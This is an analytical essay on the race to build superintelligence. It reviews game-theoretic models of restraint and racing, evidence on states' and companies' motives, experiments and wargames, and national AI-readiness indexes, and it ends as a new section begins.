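A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers the case where nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. Let P be the chance that a new superintelligence is misaligned, W the value of winning safely and D the harm of a catastrophe. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − P)W − PD, so it prefers to hold back once P exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the prisoner's dilemma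 becomes a trust dilemma.

With the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, two states level in the race could agree on careful development if they thought catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To agree that nobody will build superintelligence, they would have to think it was about 5.7 times as bad. Even that is a low threshold for anyone who takes the danger of extinction seriously, but a government that expects superintelligence to cure diseases and multiply its wealth would accept careful development much more readily than a ban.

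Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger has been rising, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley. These show concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against victory over its main rival. Leaders may also have different incentives from their states. One reader of the forum post observed that for the person in charge, superintelligence could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

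### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the race will not slow however terrible the potential catastrophe. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and contains the formal version of the "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute article.

Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, the system is worth V, and it is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. The follower gets a share S of the value of a safe system. The payoffs are

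Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that does not depend on D.

Suppose a system costs 1 to deploy, is 90% likely to be aligned, and would cause a loss of 100 to each player if it were not. With S = 0, leading beats following if the system is worth more than about 1.1, but the leader can expect to profit only if it is worth more than 12.2. The suicide region lies between these values, where players deploy despite expecting a loss. If the system is worth 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10, so each prefers to deploy first. Greater harm only widens this region. Doubling it to 200 would raise the upper limit to 23.3 and leave the lower one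 unchanged.

However, Tan compares leading only with following. If neither player deployed, both would get 0 in this example, which is better than losing 6.5. He leaves out this possibility because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep racing.

A model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND shows how much depends on that assumption. Two equal countries each choose whether to keep to a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of arriving first. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination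 game, here another name for the trust dilemma.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. A country facing a restrained rival would hold back if c were 3, but accelerate if c were 2. Once the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever the first country does, so c cancels, as it does for Tan, and accelerating is worth 2.4 however large c is. Tan explains the disagreement by saying that Abraham and colleagues study the decision before a race begins, whereas he studies a race in progress.

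In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the cost of catastrophe, C, does not cancel completely even against a racing rival, because a careful state sometimes wins anyway and its rival's unsafe system is then never used. Because of that small reduction in risk, both states will pause without any trust if C is high enough. The cost cancels only if a rival will take the risk regardless and one's own restraint would not reduce it. Two leaders who each believe this of the other will behave as Tan predicts, even if both are wrong.

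Tan also expects "warning shots" (serious but survivable AI disasters) to have little effect unless they lead to new laws or agreements, because they raise D, which cancels out. That claim seems too strong. A disaster that both governments witnessed could change what each expects the other to do, and in a trust dilemma that can be enough to make both hold back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value relative capability over absolute safety. States with those preferences would cut safety to the minimum, but the paper assumes an answer to the question that the other models leave open. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

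### When each side trusts only itself

Fear of catastrophe can also speed up a race. In the models so far, both sides' systems are equally safe. Suppose instead that a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be aligned and its rival's only 80%. Winning then has an extra benefit for that player, because it keeps the more dangerous system out of use. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities, so the incentive to win grows with the catastrophe the player fears. In the example with a loss of 100, the premium is 10, which is more than the value of the system itself.

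This is a reason to doubt that rising concern will lead to a pause. If the American and Chinese governments both came to believe that superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands, that belief would favour restraint in the models by Roussel and colleagues and by RAND. If each came to believe that it is dangerous mainly in the other's hands, concern would push both to race. According to Tan, Amodei and other company leaders have given this second kind of reason for staying at the frontier. Restraint depends at least as much on both sides agreeing that their own systems are risky as on alarm about AI in general.

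### Sharing the prize

In Tan's model, sharing the prize removes the suicide region. As the follower's share S approaches one half, the value at which leading becomes better than following rises without limit. With an equal split, the leader and follower get the same benefits and suffer the same catastrophe, but only the leader pays for deployment. Nobody gains by being first, so each player can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself.

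A share slightly below one half is enough. The required share is

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example with a loss of 100, the follower must get about 48%. If the loss were only 10, a third would be enough. When the follower gets the required share, players also wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together, counting the harm to each.

The two models in which players trade safety for speed lead to the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues find that reducing the enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, neither state ever has a reason to race when the winner's advantage is zero. In all three models, then, the danger falls when players have less to lose from a rival's success, and sharing the prize can do this without making anyone less selfish.

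But rivals may not trust a promise to share. Tan has in mind a "windfall clause", a treaty that would redistribute the gains from AGI after someone has built it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the treaty, and its rivals would know this beforehand. The same commitment problem can make war look rational when one state is about to become much stronger. The promise would be easier to believe if states owned the AGI jointly from the start, or if the winner's advantage were too small to let it dominate the others.

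Tan proposes instead that each developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. To fully align its incentives with the interests of both players, the liability would have to be 2D, twice the harm that a global catastrophe would do to one of them. Tan concedes that no company or state could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still reduce the incentive to deploy early.

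### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence instead support restraint. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also make the dangers of a pre-emptive attack, loss of control and a coup at home as grave as defeat. Since even the winner may not survive these dangers, they argue, states would prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

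In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, its expected payoff is 10t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t) from racing, so it should hold back if t is more than one ninth, or about 11%. This is why they say that verification need not be perfect. But they chose these payoffs for illustration, and the threshold is low because they assume that mutual restraint is much better than the other outcomes.

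Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, two evenly matched states with W = 1 each need about 48% confidence that the other is complying when C is 3, but only about 13% when C is 6. A state that greatly fears catastrophe can therefore accept fairly weak inspections, while one that fears it only moderately needs much better evidence of compliance.

The doubtful step in *The Manhattan Trap* is the claim that a state would not cheat once its rival had stopped. Without a rival to beat, the state could develop superintelligence slowly, with less risk of losing control than in a race. It would still face the dangers of attack and of a coup at home, but Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if these are serious enough to deter cheating. A state may also build superintelligence because it fears that its rival will. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds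 superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, despite the danger to humanity.

### Races in which players can respond

Real competitors choose repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues repeat their game until AGI arrives, which may happen at any time. In each round, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. The prospect of losing future returns may keep a country from breaking an agreement, even when the prize is tempting. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon, the prize counts for more and future rounds for less, so countries in a prisoner's dilemma have less reason to cooperate just when the danger is greatest. If both countries already fear catastrophe more than they want the prize, an early arrival does not tempt them to break the agreement.

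*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research progresses at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing together only as fast as safety does.

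Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both paced. If the danger stays constant, pacing together pays better than racing together once racing brings a yearly disaster risk above about 10%. But pacing is stable only if neither firm would gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. As in Tan's model, a disaster hurts both firms equally, but here the risk deters them from racing. A leader can limit how far the technology gets ahead of safety by stopping, and its rival can see this and respond.

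Faster safety research makes pacing easier but does not guarantee it. Racing may remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its best systems can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' progress increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot make their restraint depend on anyone else's, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When players can respond to each other, they can also use it to catch cheats. Tan argues that monitoring calms the race while everyone is far from AGI, but that a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, so he would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

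Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. Each wants to beat the others, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In his example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If the contest for first place ended but each laboratory still ignored the danger it creates for the others, more than nine-tenths of that gap would close. If the catastrophe risk at full speed were 25% instead, ending the contest would close 69% of the gap.

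These shares would be smaller if Gan had counted the shared danger first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk one. Gan also took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in his model would choose that speed. The model is therefore a possible explanation of such a race rather than evidence that one is happening.

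In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its research findings immediately, they would all move at the coordinated pace without any rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own work. Real laboratories publish late and keep secrets, and open findings would also reach foreign rivals. If one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace alone, its competitors slow down only partway, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

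## Whether the drive to dominate is what fuels the race

Game theory can show when rivals will race, but it assumes their goals rather than explaining them. A government might try to build superintelligence first because it fears what a rival would do with it, because its companies expect to make money, or because it wants to dominate other countries. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since each can lead to bigger data centres, shorter safety tests and speeches about winning.

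The difference would show if a rival verifiably stopped. A government that raced only out of fear could then stop too. A company in search of profit would carry on for as long as its product sold. A would-be dominator would also carry on, because nobody now stood in its way. Each motive therefore needs a different remedy:

| Motive | What would weaken it | What would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Assurance, backed by inspections, that the rival is holding back | Making one's own companies pay for accidents |
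| Profit | Safety rules that bind every competitor, and liability for harm | A foreign government's promise of restraint |
| Desire for dominance | Constraint by others strong enough to enforce it | A share of the benefits |

Splitting the prize calms the race in the models, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to be above everyone else.

The motives behind a race also mix and change. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including victory over Japan and an advantage over the Soviet Union. A race may therefore continue for other reasons after the fear that started it is gone.

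### The case that dominance-seeking runs deep

People care about rank in every society that anthropologists have studied closely. *The Evolution of Prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes rank gained through dominance, which rests on force or threats, from rank gained through prestige, which others give freely to people they admire. A scientist who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence may want only prestige. Wanting prestige still speeds up the race, but it is less alarming in a winner than wanting to dominate.

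The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that humans by nature want to dominate others and resent being dominated. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that nomadic foraging bands had no bosses because when some men tried to take charge, the rest of the band combined against them. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". The group began with gossip and ridicule. If those failed, its members ignored the man's orders, moved away from him or, in extreme cases, killed him. The !Kung of the Kalahari insult the meat when a hunter brings home a large animal, so that he does not start to think of himself as a chief.

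Boehm inferred his picture of prehistoric bands mostly from descriptions of recent peoples, and some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had chiefs and even slaves. If he is right, though, equality depended on a coalition that could punish ambitious people, not on an absence of ambition. This favours constraint over moral enhancement, the deliberate change of people's moral dispositions. Superintelligence might remove the check that such coalitions provided. A bully in a foraging band had to sleep among armed neighbours and needed their help to eat. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would need nobody's help, and a coalition of everyone else might be too weak to stop him.

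Offensive realism, the theory of international relations that John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), reaches a similar conclusion about states without assuming that anyone enjoys power. No authority stands above states to protect them, every great power can hurt the others, and none can be sure what the others will want in ten years. The safest position is therefore to be so strong that nobody dares attack. As a result, states that want only to survive end up seeking hegemony, or dominance over all the others in their region or the world.

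Mearsheimer thought global hegemony was practically impossible because of the oceans and the difficulty of gaining clear nuclear superiority. Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI in a 2019 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him when they say that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace international anarchy with hierarchy.

If offensive realism is correct, fear and the pursuit of dominance call for much the same remedy. Inspections can show what a rival is doing now but not what it will want later, so assurance would never be enough. But the theory predicts that states will pursue dominance more often than they have. Canada does not arm against the United States, and France and Germany stopped preparing for war with each other after fighting three in seventy years.

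### The case that it can be restrained

The best-known example of restraint is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In those four years the United States never used the bomb to force the Soviets to disarm, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to make them accept international control. The United States proposed such control in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviets rejected. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and their allies flew in food and coal.

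Some of this restraint came from weakness. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American analysts also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, which made the matter seem less urgent. The owner of a superintelligence might have neither reason to hold back. So the case shows that a state can hold a great military advantage over a hostile rival without trying to conquer it, but it is weak evidence of how a state would act if conquest were easy. An article from the Lowy Institute notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb and argues that it might not keep one on superintelligence either, unless superintelligence were decisive at once.

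Institutions also restrain ambitious people. Presidents leave office when they lose elections, courts overrule them, and legislatures refuse them money. These checks do on a large scale what the bands Boehm described did with ridicule and desertion, and they work whatever a leader's motives. But they restrain leaders much better at home than abroad, and they too depend on people who can refuse to obey.

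A race can also start without any would-be dominator, as the trust dilemma shows.

### What people do in experiments and wargames

Few experiments have tested any of this on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is one of them. It studied 338 online participants, each playing a company in a race against one other. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of experimental currency, which tied players split. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. For a player who never chose Safe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending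 on the version of the game.

Both of the experiment's main predictions failed. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. A clearer pattern came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

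The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, those with a lead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those with a lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

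The game also gave players a good financial reason to take risks, apart from any desire to dominate. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody had to weigh winning against a shared catastrophe. The results fit the idea that strangers with no quarrel respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, though they do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. An experiment designed to detect a taste for dominance would have to pay both players equally and test whether some still gave up money to finish first.

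Wargames use people closer to the real decisions. Rich Girven of RAND reports that its researchers have run 52 two-hour sessions, based on nine crisis scenarios about AGI, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND runs them to prepare officials rather than to predict events.

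*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario in which players advised the American president. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already reached it and asked for government support. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

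These choices look like responses to fear, and they changed with what the players believed about the technology. But the players already knew from the scenario that China was racing, so the exercise could show how Americans might react to a Chinese race, not whether the two countries would start one. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, a companion report on four sessions about a robot insurgency, found that players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. In both exercises, better information about the other side could have changed the advice.

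In *Intelligence Rising*, another tabletop game, people play rival governments and AI companies, so they can start a race or avoid one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Looking back on nearly four years of sessions, the game's three lead facilitators judged that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their judgement is based on experience, with no comparison group. People who sign up for a game about AI competition may also expect to compete, and they don't risk losing a real country or company.

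### Who is racing, and why

American officials talk freely about racing and dominance. The congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by announcing a race for "global dominance". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan treats AI as a contest with a single victor. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

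US policies suggest a mixture of motives. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how those policies changed. Key officials under President Biden came to fear that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of Trump's advisers have rejected that premise, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That goal is partly about market share, and the desire for profit explains it at least as well as the desire to dominate. It also fits the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government mainly concerned with keeping superintelligence from Beijing would have been unlikely to allow.

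China's intentions are less clear. SCSP, an American policy group founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, says in its *AGI Memo* (2025) that China has at least two national programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But a country can aim to build AGI without racing to build it first. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

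Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They report that most of its influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and, according to Transformer, never mentions AGI. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a state-led race would probably require.

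This is fairly strong evidence about what China is doing, but China may not be holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make no sense for them to bet everything on scale. If scarcity is the reason, a larger supply of chips could end the restraint. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so Beijing could start racing late and still be a serious competitor. More encouragingly, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that the prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

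The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. The first is much easier to see, because American companies openly compete to build AGI. Their leaders give all three kinds of reason, sometimes at once. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells AI to armed forces, has said, "We have to dominate." Amodei has proposed an "entente" in which democracies build AI quickly and deny chips to their rivals. Authoritarian countries would then have to choose whether to become liberal democracies and share the benefits or face a stronger army. His plan would produce dominance, but he defends it by pointing to what China might do with powerful AI.

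We cannot tell leaders' motives from such statements, because a leader who fears China and one who wants a government contract can make the same speech. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

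How people act when their motives conflict is better evidence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the episode was about profit and never about saving humanity, though loyalty to Altman may also have played a part. The board had the formal power to remove a leader but could not keep him out. OpenAI's employees united to bring him back, unlike the followers in Boehm's bands, who united against a man who grew too powerful.

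### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American companies and officials have largely invented the race with China. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, similarly traces talk of an AI cold war to officials and pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security.

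Some of the people who tell this story benefit from it. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration on AI policy, Transformer found, and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after publishing his case for racing, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

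In a trust dilemma, a false belief that China is racing could also become true, because it could make the United States race and China follow. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw a small example at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American action plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it shows how the process might work.

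O'Sullivan extends the criticism to superintelligence. He argues that warnings of catastrophe make AI companies look indispensable and help justify enormous valuations, while drawing attention away from present harms such as the automated monitoring of warehouse workers. He adds that calling AGI inevitable attracts the money and talent that help make it happen.

People who benefit from a claim can still be right, and many of the scientists who warn about AI do not work for AI companies. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. O'Sullivan compares current forecasts to decades of failed promises that human-level AI was about 20 years away, but that comparison is less convincing now, given METR's measurements. His argument is also in tension with itself, because investment can bring about superintelligence only if superintelligence is possible, and in that case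 the warnings deserve an answer.

The argument about China is better supported, though the publications behind it are not fully independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind the one in Transformer, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on him. American fears also had some basis in Chinese policy. They grew after the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

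If the fear of China is partly mistaken, governments may be able to reduce it fairly easily through better intelligence and regular contact between officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still race one another, because they would still have customers to win and investors to repay. An understanding with Beijing would remove their most effective argument against regulation, but changing how they compete would require domestic safety rules and liability.

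## How prepared governments and companies are

Domestic safety rules can slow a race only if someone can enforce them. To govern superintelligence, a society would need people who could detect when a system was dangerous or operating outside its permitted limits, decide how to respond, and enforce that decision on a company or agency that objected. It would also need hospitals, banks and computer networks able to withstand the damage when these safeguards failed.

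Most published measures of "AI readiness" assess how well a country can use AI, not how prepared it is for superintelligence. The two overlap, since a government without engineers will do badly on both. But a country can put every public service online and still have no way to stop a dangerous training run.

### What the national indexes measure

The best-known index comes from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments. Until recently it rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) widened the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, sorted into six groups. Four of the groups appear here, each scored out of 100:

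| Country | Overall rank | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public sector adoption | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 78.3 |
| France | 2 | 76.3 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 88.6 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 72.5 | 92.3 | 68.9 | 83.3 |
| China | 8 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 49.0 | 77.3 |
| Australia | 9 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Kenya | 68 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 62.1 | 70.7 |

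The United States ranks first largely because of its computing power and its AI industry. In both areas it leads the next country, China, by more than 13 points. It scores lower than China on governance and comes ninth on resilience. More chips and better companies help a government use AI, but they also increase the danger it has to manage when governing superintelligence, so a country could climb this ranking while becoming less ready to govern it.

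The resilience group comes closest to that second sense, because it includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. It also covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. Kenya ranks 18th in the world for resilience, ahead of Canada, Finland and Switzerland, but a country doesn't need to control any company that might build superintelligence to rank that high.

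The figures also warrant some caution. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. Cruz (2025) reports the December ranks, which put China sixth and the Philippines 49th. The corrected ranks are eighth and 43rd. Iida and colleagues also think the scores probably underrate China, because outsiders can see little of what its government does.

Other indexes have similar aims. The International Monetary Fund rates 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and regulation, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assesses how well central governments are prepared to use AI "strategically and responsibly", including whether they have oversight bodies. It has no data for the United States, which did not take part. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) is more relevant because it tracks the governance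 of AI itself, with 43 indicators for 40 countries. However, some of its evidence comes from policy documents, which show what a government intends better than what it could do in a crisis.

### How well a society could take a shock

The harm an AI system does depends partly on the society around it. A tool for breaking into computers will do more damage in a country whose hospitals run old software. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) present a method for assessing such differences. An assessor picks a danger, then collects indicators of how exposed a country is to it and how well the country could respond.

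An early abstract, also titled *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, named three things to measure: vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential. The full paper divides resilience into coping and adaptive capacity, and treats the capacity to transform as part of the latter. Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks:

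| Category | What it covers | One finding for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society easier to harm | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had trained for chemical or biological emergencies in the past year |
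| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that make harm rarer or milder, including lasting changes to institutions | 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

An example of transformation would be using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical computer systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources are rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of dangerous biological research, but earned only 50% of the available marks and did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It also ranked fourth for resilience in the Oxford Insights index, although only about one government body in seven met its own cybersecurity requirements. Some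 of the evidence is weak, such as a grade of B minus that Anthropic's model Claude gave to a national emergency plan.

The trial covered only people misusing AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to say what a prepared society would have. A country can count its stocks of medicine, but it is much less clear what it should have ready for an AI system that nobody can correct. The omission is a serious gap for anyone using the framework to judge readiness for superintelligence.

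In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) filled part of the gap by adapting the method to companies that deploy AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. They defined 16 indicators, including how quickly someone can halt an agent and whether the company discloses incidents. To test the indicators, they searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

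Microsoft's documents were strongest where safety helps sell products, such as security software and tools for checking an agent's identity. They were weaker on red lines fixed in advance, duties to shut systems down, repairing harm to others and disclosing incidents. The documents had 25 passages on risk thresholds, more than on any other indicator, yet Simons and colleagues found firm commitments lacking. Many critical risks fell into a "sensitive" category that leads to an internal notification instead of a ban. Microsoft may have safeguards it does not describe, or describe some that it does not follow, and one company is a small sample. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies make fewer commitments where keeping them might be expensive.

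### Sentience, and what experts expect

Rost's index measures only how prepared a country is for credible evidence that an AI system is sentient, meaning that it can feel pleasure or suffering. He does not claim that any system is. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law and medicine each count for 20% of the index, while public institutions, research, public debate and the ability to adapt each count for 15%.

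The highest score among the 31 jurisdictions was the United Kingdom's 49 out of 100, and the average was 33. Research scored higher than the professions in every jurisdiction, by about 34 points on average. Scientists have studied consciousness for decades, but a doctor or judge faced with a claim about a machine's suffering would have little guidance.

Language models proposed the scores, and Rost's organisation then reviewed them with advisers over several rounds. No independent raters scored the countries without seeing the models' answers. In repeated runs, the Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50, enough to change its readiness tier. Sweden's published category scores give a total of 33, but Rost lists 36.25, and rounding could explain at most half a point of the difference. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference to the ranking, but they cannot correct errors in the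 scores.

A single factor explains about 71% of the variation across Rost's six categories. Rost interprets it as general readiness, but it might also reflect a country's wealth or the models' overall assessment of how well the country is run. Even so, his main finding is believable, because few institutions have had reason to prepare for this question. Superintelligence would bring many unfamiliar problems, and good general institutions do not automatically produce plans for them.

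*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on an Elon University survey of experts in technology, academia, government and other fields. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least part of the survey between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. When asked how resilient most people would be in adjusting to this change, 10% answered very, 43% somewhat, 36% a little and 9% not at all.

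In their summary, Anderson and Rainie highlight the 45% of respondents who expected little or no resilience, but 53% expected at least some. Neither figure represents experts in general, because the researchers chose whom to invite, fewer than one in ten replied, and most of those who gave a location were in North America. The question is also ambiguous. Many respondents thought people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient, and experts might disagree about whether that is successful adjustment or surrender.

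The survey was about everyday life, so it cannot show whether experts think governments could control superintelligence. In the written answers, which are more relevant, many respondents wanted institutions to act first, with independent safety audits before release, enforceable limits on what AI may do, and international treaties. Events a few months later tested some of the institutions they had in mind.

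### Detecting and disclosing

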